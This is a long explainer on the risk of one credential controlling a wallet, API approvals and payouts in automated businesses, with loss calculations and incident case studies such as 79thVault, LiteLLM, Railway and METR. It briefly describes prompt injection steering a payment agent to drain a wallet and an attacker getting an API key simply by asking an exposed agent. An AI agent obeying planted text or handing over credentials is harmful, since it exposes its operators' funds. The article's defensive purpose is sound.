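# One key for wallet, API approvals and payouts: the risk of concentrated authority in automated systems

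## What does it mean for one key to control a wallet, API approvals and payouts?

Some businesses let a program collect customer payments, buy services from other companies over the internet and pay suppliers on a schedule, with no person approving each step. To do this, the program needs credentials, which are secrets that other computer systems accept as proof of its authority. Examples include passwords, API keys that let a program use an online service, and private keys that sign transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet.

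Authority is concentrated when one credential grants several powers that could otherwise check one another. In an automated business, these powers are holding the funds, approving what outside services and programs may do, and sending payments. Anyone who obtains the credential, or steers the program that holds it, gets all three at once.

### Private keys and signatures

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, with no bank in charge. An owner controls funds on the ledger with a private key, a secret number that the owner's software picks at random. The software uses the private key to compute a public key, then uses the public key to compute an address, which serves as an account number. The computation works only in one direction, so publishing the address does not expose the private key.

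To move funds, the software creates a transaction specifying an amount and a recipient's address, then signs it with the private key. Other computers on the network can verify that the signature came from the key behind the sending address without seeing the key. They also check that the balance covers the transfer and that a running counter is correct, which prevents the same signed transaction from being submitted twice. An ordinary account has no field for the owner's identity or a list of approved suppliers, so the network checks authority only by verifying the signature.

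The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys. The coins themselves stay on the ledger. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of developer documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". A thief therefore needs only a copy of the key, and because the original stays in place, the owner may notice nothing until the balance falls.

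### Why a signed transfer is hard to undo

A bank can reverse a mistaken transfer because it keeps the ledger and can post a correcting entry. A blockchain has no such operator to appeal to. It stores transactions in blocks, and each block includes a short fingerprint computed from the block before it. Altering an old transaction changes its block's fingerprint, which then fails to match the one in the next block, so the other computers reject the altered copy. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call such transactions "final by design". The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, says that money sent in cryptocurrency usually comes back only if the recipient returns it, whereas credit and debit cards carry legal protections and a process for disputing a charge.

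Stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and keeps at a steady price, usually one US dollar, are a partial exception because the company can freeze them. The journalists' consortium ICIJ found that the two largest issuers behave differently. Tether told the consortium that it had reissued $1.1 billion of tokens that criminals had obtained illicitly. Circle, which issues the USDC token, freezes only under legal process. In August 2025 it followed a court order to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a man in Wisconsin. When a judge later ordered it to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff, Circle said it had no technical means of doing so, which several specialists dispute. A thief can move tokens in seconds, long before a court can order a freeze, so a freeze helps mainly when the thief leaves them where they are.

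### How an API key differs

An API lets one program use another company's service, and an API key is the secret string the program sends with each request. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* describes these keys as bearer credentials, which the service usually accepts from anyone who presents them. In that respect an API key is no safer than a private key. The difference is that an API provider keeps the accounts and can restrict a key to certain services, disable it, or forgive a bill.

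A provider can forgive a bill for unauthorized use, but it may decline to. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer who was alerted to a $3,000 charge and saw another $5,000 go through while he looked for the cause. When he shut the service down minutes later, the total was $10,138, despite the spending caps he said he had set. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud, and at the time of the report it had refused him a refund. In February 2026, somebody ran up an $82,000 bill for three developers in Mexico in two days, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, and Google had offered no adjustment when the story appeared.

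Revocation can also lag, leaving a deleted credential usable for a while. Aikido Security deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. Some requests succeeded up to 23 minutes after deletion, and the median across ten trials was about 16 minutes, as reported in Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. Newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute and service-account keys in about five seconds, so the long delay comes from the design of one type of key. A private key on an ordinary account is worse, because nobody can revoke it. If it is stolen, the owner can only try to move the remaining funds to a new address before the thief does.

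### The three powers

Holding funds means being able to decide where a balance goes. On a blockchain, the private key gives that ability; at a bank or payment company, it comes from whatever login or API key the company accepts for the account.

There are two kinds of approval, and they are easy to confuse. The first, an API approval, lets a program or service act on an account. For example, a business might let a supplier's software bill it each month or let an accounting program read its transactions. The account provider records the permission in its own systems and can withdraw it there.

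A token allowance is a permission recorded on the blockchain that lets another address take up to a set amount of a token. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) specifies how this works for tokens on Ethereum. The owner calls a function named "approve" with a spender's address and an amount. The spender can then call "transferFrom" to withdraw tokens from the owner's balance, in one or more withdrawals, up to that amount. Each new call to "approve" replaces the previous amount, so the owner can cancel an allowance by setting it to zero. A later extension, *ERC-2612* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals), lets the owner grant an allowance by signing a message, without sending a transaction. Both methods use the owner's private key, and cancelling an API key at the supplier's website does not cancel the allowance.

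The third power is sending payouts, which are payments that software makes by rule or schedule, without a person acting each time. Examples include payroll runs, automatic refunds, and a program that pays a few cents for every request it makes to a data service.

### How the powers end up in one credential

Authority can become concentrated in one key through convenience alone, without anyone planning it. The x402 protocol lets a program pay for an API call as it makes the call, usually in stablecoins. Sample code in x402's *Quickstart for Buyers* reads a private key from an environment variable, a named setting on the server that programs can read when they run. The code creates a "signer" from the key, and the software then pays for requests automatically.

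If the developer next wants to pay contractors, the existing signer can do it with a few more lines of code. It can also grant the token allowance that a trading program needs. Some services accept a wallet's signature as a login, so the same key can open an account with them and approve what they may do. A second key would need its own funding, backup and upkeep, and would bring no visible benefit during development. In *Stop pasting private keys into Cursor*, Alchemy, which sells an alternative, describes how developers paste a private key into a settings file that their coding agent can read, although a private key is "all or nothing".

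Sometimes the secrets are separate but stored in the same server settings. A sample application from Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, takes both the secret part of an API key and the seed from which software derives a wallet's private keys as environment variables. Anyone who can read the server's settings gets both, so in practice access to the server acts as a single credential for the two.

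A key can also gain powers after its owner has forgotten about it. The consultancy DoiT explains that when a developer switched on Google's Gemini AI service in a project, every unrestricted API key in that project could gain access to it without warning, including keys that had sat in public web pages for years to display maps. The owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil reported such a case in a forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. He had created the key in 2021 for Google Maps alone. On June 10, 2026, his card was charged $7,500 within an hour, when his usual bill was about $44 a month.

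In a more recent guide, Coinbase's *Quickstart* for paying for an API, the company manages the wallet and the developer's server stores no private key. The server still needs a credential to prove to the wallet provider that it may request a payment. If that credential has no limits, one key still controls the wallet, API approvals and payouts.

### Why agents sharpen the problem

An agent is a program driven by an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment function. Unlike older payment software, which follows fixed rules, an agent decides for itself which supplier to use or whether an invoice looks right. Two features of how agents work make concentrated authority more dangerous.

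Agents run unattended, so their credentials must always be usable without a person present. In a demonstration from Avalanche, a blockchain platform, the user funds an agent's wallet once, with $0.75 for example. The agent then signs a $0.02 payment for each price lookup without showing a confirmation window. Skipping confirmation makes the agent convenient, but it also removes a chance for a person to notice an odd payment.

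Agents also read text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails, invoices and responses from paid services. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in this material that the agent treats as an instruction. Algithami (2026) warns in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that a manipulated agent could drain a wallet before any human intervened. The security firm Halborn points out that even without an attacker, an agent caught in a loop can repeat a payment until the money runs out. The key itself can also leak if the agent can see it. According to developer documentation from Base, another blockchain, a key that appears in an agent's conversation can end up in logs and caches, where other systems may read it.

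None of this makes the agent independent. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet automates payment, and that the operator can still shut down the servers on which the agent runs. They list among the field's misconceptions the idea that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own, which companies that sell agent wallets often claim. Ordinary financial systems offer programs similar automation without a blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) likewise treats the agent as acting under delegated authority, with a person or institution as the legal principal. However, shutting down the agent does not stop a thief who has already copied the key.

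### An invented example business

A hypothetical small business sells market reports. An agent does most of the work, including buying data and computing through paid APIs and paying the firm's contractors every day. The business holds $200,000 in USDC, including $5,000 kept ready for payouts. One private key, stored in the server's settings, controls the full $200,000. Some services also accept that key's signature as a login, so the agent uses the key to open accounts and approve what those services may do.

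Buying from paid APIs in this way is no longer unusual, and the payment company Stripe publishes instructions for merchants who want to accept x402 payments. Suppose the agent needs to look up a price, and the lookup costs $0.02, as in the Avalanche demonstration. The purchase works as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the private key authorises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests the price from the data service. | Nothing yet |
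| 2 | The service replies with the code "402 Payment Required", the amount, the token and the address to pay. | Nothing yet; the seller sets these terms |
| 3 | The payment software on the business's server signs a payment of $0.02. | A transfer of that sum from the business's address to the seller's |
| 4 | The software repeats the request with the signed payment attached. | Access to the data, since the payment takes the place of an API key |
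| 5 | A facilitator, a company that handles settlement for the seller, checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. | Nothing further; the signature from step 3 suffices |
| 6 | The ledger records the transfer and the service returns the data with a receipt. | Nothing further, and the business cannot withdraw its signature |

Paying for computing works a little differently because the cost depends on use. Under x402's usage-based scheme, a signature from the key authorizes a maximum charge. The seller then charges the actual amount, up to that limit, so the business learns the exact price after signing.

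In the evening the agent pays the contractors. It reads their invoices, works out each amount and signs each transfer with the same key. Only the firm's own bookkeeping separates the $5,000 for payouts from the rest of the wallet. On the ledger, one address holds the full $200,000, and a signed transfer of all of it to an unknown address would pass the same checks as the payment of $0.02.

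## Why does the loss grow when several powers share one key?

A thief who copies the example business's private key can take the whole $200,000 in one transfer. Using the same key for the wallet, API approvals and payouts makes such a theft more likely, because each job needs access to the key. A thief who steals the key through any one of these jobs also gains control of the other two.

### More places to steal from

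Suppose the business has grown and now uses three machines. The owner manages the reserve from an office computer. One server opens accounts with data suppliers and approves what their services may do. A second server runs the agent that reads invoices and pays contractors. If all three jobs use the same key, each machine needs a copy, and a thief has to find only one copy.

Thieves usually attack the machines rather than the cryptography. Breaking into a system may take less time and money, according to NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the agency's guidance. The draft lists factors that should affect how long a key stays in use, including the number of copies and where they are, staff turnover, the number of computers that share the key and the volume of transactions. Using a key for more jobs tends to make all of these factors worse.

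The business could keep the key in a single signing service and have the three machines log in to request signatures. If the service signs every request, a thief could still steal a login from any of the three machines and use it to get anything signed that the key can sign.

When one key has several uses, exposing it for one use exposes it for all of them. For years, Google told developers that they could publish certain API keys, because the keys only identified a project for billing. Keys that were already on public web pages later gained access to Gemini. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, 2026) reports that a search of a public web archive from November 2025 found 2,863 live keys that also worked with Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself, one of whose keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023.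 Google first called the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug a week later. Leon argues that public and secret uses should have had different kinds of key from the start.

### Every leak costs everything

With separate keys, how much a thief can steal depends on which machine they break into. Someone who breaks into the payout server might get only the $5,000 set aside for contractors. If the three machines share one key, a thief can steal $200,000 by breaking into any of them.

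The shared key also removes the checks that might have stopped the theft. Suppose the business allows payouts only to approved contractors and caps each payout at $5,000. A thief with only the payout key is limited by both rules, but a thief with the shared key can approve a new "contractor", raise the limit to $200,000 and send the money. Each of the three requests carries a valid signature, so the software accepts them all, and the business's records show that all three came from the right credential.

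*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the remedy separation of privilege. The paper argues that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, provided that different programs, organisations or people hold them, because then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. A second signature from the same key would not help, since whoever can produce the first can produce the second.

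### Working out the expected loss

In this illustration, the owner's computer (custody) has a 3% chance of leaking its key each year, the approvals server 2% and the payout server 5%. We assume for now that the leaks are independent, so a leak in one place doesn't change the chance of a leak in another.

The shared key stays secret only if none of the three machines leaks it. The probability of that is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 90.31%, so the probability of a leak is 9.69%. Adding the three leak probabilities gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which more than one machine leaks the key. The expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is 9.69% of $200,000, or about $19,400 a year.

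If each job has its own key instead, the business can move $195,000 to an address that only the custody key controls and leave $5,000 at an address for the payout key. This example assumes that the approval key alone can't move any money.

- Custody: 3% × $195,000 = $5,850
- Approvals: 2% × $0 = $0
- Payouts: 5% × $5,000 = $250

The total is $6,100 a year, less than a third of the earlier figure, because the loss per leak has fallen. The chance that something leaks is still 9.69%, because the business has the same three machines with the same weaknesses.

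| What leaks during the year | Chance | Loss with one shared key | Loss with separate keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.31% | $0 | $0 |
| The approvals server only | 1.84% | $200,000 | $0 |
| The payout server, but not the owner's computer | 4.85% | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| The owner's computer, but not the payout server | 2.85% | $200,000 | $195,000 |
| Both the owner's computer and the payout server | 0.15% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

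In a year with a leak, the average loss drops from $200,000 to about $63,000, but a business that counted only break-ins would see no improvement because their number does not fall.

For a small firm, the chance of ruin may matter more than the average loss. Separate keys cut the yearly chance of losing the reserve from 9.69% to 3%. Over five years, if nothing else changes, they cut it from about 40% to about 14%. The custody key accounts for $5,850 of the remaining $6,100 average loss, so further protection would help most there.

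The $250 for payouts is a little optimistic because it assumes somebody notices the theft before the business refills the payout address. Otherwise, a thief who still has the key can take the next $5,000 as well.

### When all the keys sit on one server

Leaks are rarely independent in practice, but the $6,100 depends only on each key's own chance of leaking, so it stays the same even if leaks tend to coincide. The shared key's figure falls, because leaks that coincide leave more years with no leak at all. In the extreme case, where the other two machines leak only in years when the payout server does, the shared key leaks in 5% of years and still costs $10,000 a year.

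Putting the separate keys in the same place is a much bigger problem. If the business keeps everything in one server's settings, as it did at the start, and that server has a 5% chance of leaking each year, the expected loss with one key is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000 a year. With three keys, it is 5% of $195,000 plus 5% of $5,000, which is also $10,000. Splitting the key doesn't reduce the loss because an intruder who can read one setting can read the other two, and the business now has two more secrets to manage.

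The business does not need a separate machine for every key, though. If it moves only the custody key to the owner's computer and leaves the other two on the server, the expected loss is back to $6,100.

Three machines may also overlap in ways that are harder to see, such as sharing an administrator, a backup or a password manager. Suppose the administrator's laptop can log in to all three, and there is an additional 1% chance each year that someone takes it over. The expected loss with separate keys then rises by almost a third, from $6,100 to about $8,000. Alqithami notes that operators of wallets that divide signing among several parties reinforce independence with distinct machines, environments and access controls, but having several keys is no evidence that any of these measures are in place.

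### Is the approval key really harmless?

The calculation so far treats the approval key as worthless to a thief. That is reasonable if the key only lets an accounting program read transactions. If it lets a service run up charges, a bill like the $10,138 one that a Google customer received would add about $200 a year to the expected loss (2% of $10,138), which the business could probably absorb.

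Token allowances are more serious. On an ordinary account, only the account's own private key can grant one, so a key that grants allowances over the reserve is the custody key. A smart-contract wallet, which uses a program on the blockchain to enforce its spending rules, can give that power to a different key. A thief who gets that key can grant a $195,000 allowance to an address they choose and then collect the money. A leak of either key now exposes the reserve. The chance of that is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.94%, and the total expected loss rises to about $9,900 a year, $3,800 more than if the approval key were harmless.

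An approval can also be dangerous after the key has signed it. In many stablecoin payments, the payer signs an authorization and somebody else submits it to the blockchain. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 26,653 such authorizations for USDC on the Base blockchain and found that 98.7% followed a path that any holder of the signature could redeem. This figure measures exposure and does not show that anyone stole money. Whoever submits the signature cannot alter what the wallet signed, because the token's program checks those fields. But the program does not enforce purchase terms that the signature leaves out, which may include which order the payment is for or which company should submit it.

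The harm a stray approval can do depends on what it restricts. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) offers a proof that a signed permission can stay within the owner's instructions only if it constrains the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. A one-minute approval to pay a named data seller $0.02 is close to harmless in anyone's hands, but an unlimited allowance with no expiry date puts the entire balance it can reach at risk.

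### The case for a single key

If the business kept a single key only on the owner's computer and did everything from there, the expected loss would be 3% of $200,000, or $6,000 a year, which is $100 less than with three keys. Holding several powers in one key therefore need not raise the chance of a leak, which depends on what the machine holding the key is used for. The owner's computer has a low risk because it does very little. Once an agent on it reads strangers' invoices and signs payments every evening, it takes on the risks of the payout server. A firm that makes a few payments a month by hand may reasonably stay with one key, but a firm that pays people automatically cannot expect the risk to stay at 3%.

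Keys can also be lost. Nobody can reset the private key of an ordinary account, so a business that loses its only copy loses the money. A shared key with copies on three machines is hard to lose, whereas three separate keys each need their own backup. Suppose the shared key could never be lost and each separate key had a 1% chance of being lost every year. Separate keys would then cost an extra $2,000 a year, compared with the $13,300 they save. The chance of losing each key would have to reach about 6.6% a year to cancel the saving. That is high, but possible for a business with poor backups.

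Simplicity also matters for security. Saltzer and Schroeder list it first among their design principles because normal use does not reveal mistakes that allow unwanted access. Dividing the keys means writing rules about which program may do what and when the payout address gets a refill, and any of those rules may be wrong. NIST warns that where people distribute keys manually and make errors, changing keys more often can increase the risk of exposure, and that fewer, well-controlled handovers may be safer. The warning is about how often to replace a key, but the same reasoning applies to how many keys a small team can manage.

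Splitting authority across several keys can also slow a system down. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, finds that multi-signature schemes and narrowly limited API credentials reduce exposure but add delays that high-frequency trading may not tolerate. Paying contractors once a day leaves plenty of time for these delays. Separate keys also have running costs, which depend on the tools a business chooses.

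NIST's rule that a key should generally serve only one purpose does not strictly forbid using the same key to grant allowances and send payouts. NIST uses "purpose" to mean a cryptographic job such as encryption or signing, and both of these actions are signing. It also allows one key where a single process provides several services.

The reasons behind the rule still apply. Limiting what a key does limits the damage if it leaks, and different uses may call for different lifetimes. A key on a busy payout server should change fairly often, but changing the key of an ordinary account means moving its whole balance to a new address. With one key for everything, each routine replacement requires moving $200,000.

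### Which powers are worst to combine?

A business that cannot manage three keys might settle for two, and then it matters a good deal which powers share a key. The table is based on the same leak chances as before and, except in the last row, on the assumption that the approval power moves no money.

| Powers that share a key | Yearly chance of losing the reserve | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
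| None | 3% | $6,100 |
| Approvals and payouts | 3% | $6,200 |
| Custody and approvals | 4.94% | $9,900 |
| Custody and payouts | 7.85% | $15,700 |
| All three | 9.69% | $19,400 |
| Approvals and payouts, where approvals include raising the payout limit | 9.69% | $19,200 |

Custody and payouts are a bad pair to combine because the key to the largest sum then has to sit on the most exposed machine. Combining approvals and payouts costs only $100 a year, unless the same key can also raise the limit on what moves from the reserve to the payout address. In that case, shown in the last row, a thief can draw out the reserve through the payout address. Keeping a separate custody key on the owner's computer then saves the business less than $200 a year compared with having one key for everything.

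A pair of powers can be dangerous because it joins a lot of money to a lot of exposure, or because it joins a power to the check on that power. Accountants have long worried about the second danger. GAO, the US government's audit office, tells federal managers in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) to divide duties so that no individual controls all the critical stages of a process or overrides an automated one. It also expects changes to a system's configuration to be authorized, tested and independently reviewed. Approving suppliers and paying them are one such pair, since anyone who can do both can invent a supplier and pay it. Spending money and setting the spending limit are another.

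A limit works only if the party it restrains cannot change it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with the descriptor register, a piece of hardware that holds the boundaries of the memory a program may use. The computer checks every memory request against these boundaries. If any program could load its own boundaries into the register, they write, "there would be no protection", even though the checking hardware still worked perfectly. They therefore let only a supervisor program change the boundaries, and stop ordinary programs from giving themselves supervisor status.

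The payout limit needs the same treatment. If the agent's own software enforces the $5,000 cap, an intruder on the agent's server can delete it. Gong recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply when the software directing the agent misbehaves. But moving the limit into the wallet is not enough if the payout key can still edit the wallet's settings.

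Working out how much a thief could take with a key means checking both what the key can do now and which permissions it can change. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of finding out whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. One must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the access rule, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. For the payout key, the first check is whether it can send more than $5,000, and the next is whether it can raise the limit. If it can do neither but can appoint a new administrator, and an administrator can raise the limit, then a thief with the key could still take the whole $200,000.

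## What happened when such keys were stolen?

An attacker took about $50 million from Infini, a financial service that runs as programs on a blockchain, by working through a chain of permissions much like the one in the O'Hara example. Infini's programs allowed a caller to use a sensitive function only if the caller held the role assigned to it. The theft began with transactions from an address that held administrative privileges, which the attacker used to reach the money, according to Check Point Research's *How an attacker drained 50m from a defi protocol through role escalation*. Infini believes somebody had obtained the address's private key, but Check Point Research thought it too early to say how.

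In the Infini theft, one key held several powers, and the remedy is to remove some of them. In other recorded thefts, the keys were separate but stored in the same place, so a thief could take them all in one break-in. Storing those keys apart would have helped more than giving each one fewer powers.

### One key that could do too much

79thVault, a project on the BNB Chain blockchain, issued a token named 79AU, which people traded for the stablecoin USDT through a pool on the exchange PancakeSwap. On October 7, 2026, while the project was telling users about a "system update", somebody used one of its keys to drain most of the USDT from that pool. Early estimates put the loss at up to $12.5 million (Antipov, 2026, *Ограбление под видом техобслуживания*, in Russian).

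The key controlled an address with an "operator" role, which allowed it to take 79AU from any address, including the pool's. The operator needed no token allowance, so one key combined the authority of the owner who approves a withdrawal with that of the spender who collects it. The project required no second signature or waiting period.

The pool made it possible to get $12.5 million by taking tokens that only this project issued. A pool of this kind holds two tokens and sets its price so that the product of the two balances stays the same through every trade. Suppose it holds 100 tokens and $100, a product of 10,000. Ignoring fees, someone who already owned another 90 tokens could sell them to the pool for about $47.40, leaving it with 190 tokens and about $52.60.

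The operator could instead take 90 tokens out of the pool itself. A function named "sync" then sets the pool's current balances, 10 tokens and $100, as its new starting point, with a product of 1,000. Selling the 90 tokens back leaves 100 tokens and $10 in the pool, so the operator receives $90 without having put anything in. Removing and selling back any share of the pool's tokens yields the same share of its dollars.

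In the theft, the operator's address moved 2.01 million 79AU to an outside wallet, and about 95 trades sold them back into the pool. The pool's USDT fell from about $15.2 million to $3.9 million. The analytics firm Bitquery later found a second seller who was missing from the early count, and raised the total to $14.35 million. The second seller waited about five hours before taking another $1.75 million. Someone else with a key that could pause the token would have had those five hours to act.

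The pool was protected against a different kind of theft. Depositors in a pool receive liquidity tokens, which they can later exchange for a share of the reserves. About 79% of this pool's liquidity tokens no longer existed, so nobody could use them to withdraw that share. The operator's key bypassed this protection because it moved 79AU directly.

79thVault said that an attacker had obtained the operator's private key, and blamed weaknesses in how it managed access. GoPlus Security, which traced the first transactions, thought an insider theft was also possible. Oddly, a message offering the thief a 10% reward for returning the money came from the same address that had made the withdrawals. That proves little, because a thief and the owner would both have had the key, and the ledger would not show which of them sent the message.

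On October 9, someone who has not come forward sent 15,000 BNB (the blockchain's own coin), worth about $11 million, to an address that the team had named. The two sellers had converted their takings into 17,881 BNB, so about 84% came back. A rule requiring a second person's key would have obstructed a lone insider as well as an outsider with one stolen key, so the case for it doesn't depend on who did it. Such a rule can also fail, and White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a theft from a service that divides its signing key among 150 operators.

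### Master keys for AI services

API keys can concentrate authority in the same way. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets a company's software reach many AI providers through one address. It stores a key for each provider, and an administrator controls the whole installation with a master key. Anyone who has the master key can use the providers without stealing their individual keys.

Attackers found a leaked master key for managing requests to AI models, which nobody had revoked. They used it to steal tokens for GitHub, where developers keep their code, and then to publish a malicious software package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The package stole credentials and put a backdoor on the computers of people who installed it.

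A thief doesn't always need a leaked key. The security company Wiz tried the example key "sk-1234" on 3,074 LiteLLM installations that it could reach from the internet, and 294 accepted it as the administrator's key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that accepting the key exposed the stored provider keys and, in Wiz's tests, opened access to cloud accounts. The count doesn't show how many of these installations attackers had already entered.

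An ordinary login could be nearly as dangerous as a stolen key. A flaw that LiteLLM fixed in August 2026 let any logged-in user redirect a request to a server of their choice with LiteLLM's own provider key attached. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a technical blog post, explains that LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check did not look inside nested fields. An allowlist would have rejected any setting that was not explicitly permitted.

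### Railway: many secrets in one place

Railway is a cloud company that runs other people's programs. Its customers store passwords, API keys and sometimes wallet keys as environment variables, the same kind of server setting that holds the example business's private key. In October 2026 an attacker got into Railway's systems and decrypted some of these settings.

The break-in at Railway started on the servers that turn customers' code into working programs. Several customers' jobs shared one virtual machine, and a previously unknown flaw let the attacker read some files outside their own job. One file held a credential that the build servers used to deliver finished programs. Railway intended the credential for completing builds "and nothing else", according to the company's own account, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026).

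Railway intended to apply least privilege, but its internal scheduling system didn't enforce it and accepted the credential as proof of a trusted program. The attacker used the credential to read records of other builds, some of which contained customers' secrets. *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives the number as 353. The credential could also fetch saved copies of source code, including the code for many of Railway's own services. The attacker could see from this code how the company's systems fitted together, and ran AI agents to look for more weaknesses.

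The attacker reached far more secrets by a second route. Railway had misconfigured the setting that controlled which outside identities its cloud account trusted. Through this the attacker gained temporary access, then obtained a login key for a management server, which held the means to decrypt customers' settings. The times below are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event | Time since the theft of the build credential |
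|---|---|---|
| October 20, 07:28 | The attacker exploits the flaw and obtains the build credential | – |
| October 20, 13:58 | An alert about unusual requests reaches the engineer on call | 6 h 30 min |
| October 20, 17:03 | Railway stops all builds | 9 h 35 min |
| October 20, 17:28 | Railway revokes and replaces the build credential | 10 h |
| October 21, 04:42 to 07:14 | The attacker sends decryption requests, mainly for AI providers' keys | 21 h 14 min to 23 h 46 min |
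| October 21, 07:22 | Railway stops builds again | 23 h 54 min |
| October 21, 09:24 | Railway finishes removing the attacker | 25 h 56 min |
| October 21, 20:44 | Railway publishes its first warning to customers | 37 h 16 min |

Railway noticed the attacker within a working day and had engineers on the problem around the clock. Revoking the stolen credential stopped the attacker from using it, but the attacker already had a copy of the source code, and Railway reopened builds without knowing this. The settings were encrypted, but the attacker reached a server that could request their decryption, which began more than eleven hours after the credential was revoked.

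Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted settings in at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. It can give only an upper bound because the logs show where decryption could have succeeded, not exactly what the attacker took. Thieves used the stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges, a figure that TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* (2026) also reports. Railway is asking the providers for refunds and has promised to cover any charges they don't refund. It believes the attacker wanted to resell the AI keys to people who train new models on the output of existing ones.

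Wallet keys stored in the same settings may also have been stolen. *A Hosting Company Was Breached* (Stone, 2026) reports that the security researcher Taylor Monahan counted more than 500 transactions that drained about $371,000 from over 200 addresses on at least 19 blockchains. Railway has not confirmed that the wallets belonged to its customers. Monahan says the draining began at least two hours before the company disclosed the breach, which fits the timeline. The spread across so many blockchains looks like someone working through a list of keys, but the list could have come from somewhere else. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month, including OpenCode. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the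 OpenCode breach may have exposed the AI keys of 1.4% of users. Investigators have found no flaw common to all the platforms and no proof that one group was responsible.

The wallets lost less than $1,900 each on average, so AI keys accounted for most of the financial damage. But the wallets' owners have no provider to ask for a refund.

Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, told every user to replace every stored secret immediately, but also explained that nobody could release a new version of a program until builds resumed. Railway restored builds for all plans about 26 hours later. A customer who cancelled a supplier's key straight away might therefore have had a program running for a day with a key that no longer worked, but waiting to cancel it would have left a thief able to use it.

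If the example business had kept its one private key in the settings of a server hosted by a company that suffered the same kind of breach, it could have lost $200,000 before the warning appeared. If it had used separate keys and kept the custody key on the owner's computer, the thief would have found only the payout and approval keys, and could have taken $5,000 plus whatever charges the approval key allowed.

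### METR: one power without a limit

A stolen key can be expensive even if it does only one thing. In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and used up credits worth about $600,000. The key gave access to publicly available models, but it held no funds and approved nothing on anyone else's behalf.

METR (2026) traces the leak of an API key to a researcher who was running agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had put the agents' control page on the internet behind a Google login, but the software, written by an AI model, had a flaw that silently disabled the login. The page stayed open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, then added their own login so that they could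 return.

The spending continued for three weeks, averaging roughly $29,000 a day. METR often runs large tests, so heavy use and strange error messages were normal, and only some people could see on its dashboard the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding rate limits. The AI developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived, and it offered no way to limit spending on that type of key. The three developers in Mexico whose stolen Gemini key cost $82,000 had been paying about $180 a month, according to Maruccia, so the jump was much easier to notice.

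The key had no spending limit that the thief could not change. Dividing its powers among several keys would have achieved little, since it had only one power. METR had already separated its more sensitive credentials, including those for unreleased models, and the researcher whose server leaked had no access to them. METR and its outside security consultants found no sign that the attacker got further than the one key, which suggests that this separation kept a costly theft from becoming much more serious.

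METR's other incident shows how such a separation can fail by accident. In May 2026 METR exposed a database that was supposed to contain only results from less sensitive models. Somebody had put sensitive results in it by mistake, and a bug made them reachable from the internet. An independent researcher reported the problem. Attackers probing METR at the time had touched the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug. After the March theft METR added spending alerts to keys where it could, and after the May incident it moved its public applications to separate infrastructure.

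Theft through a payout key is easier to notice than theft of donated AI credits, because contractors complain when they aren't paid. If a thief emptied the example business's payout address, someone would probably notice that evening. But a thief who added a false $100 invoice every day would collect $2,100 over three weeks, and might go unnoticed because every real contractor would still be paid. The $5,000 balance limits how much a thief can take at once, but somebody has to compare the payments with the work to catch the slower theft.

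### Testing with planted keys

The organisations that lost money wrote much of this record, and they have reputations to protect. Outsiders can check some of it. Bitquery could correct the figure for 79thVault because the transactions were on a public ledger, but only Railway and the AI providers can verify the $740,000 figure. METR's consultants reviewed its findings. METR also showed the text to several AI companies before publication and made small wording changes.

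Thefts that good controls stop are much less likely to be made public. The theft of a key with a $50 limit rarely makes the news, so a business can't use published cases to work out how often keys leak or how much limits save on average. A partial exception is the payments company Triple-A, which in July 2026 found unauthorized access to wallets holding its own money after an attacker tricked someone into helping. The company says it contained the incident in about three hours and all client payments continued as normal. It has an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but keeping client payments separate from those wallets may well have helped.

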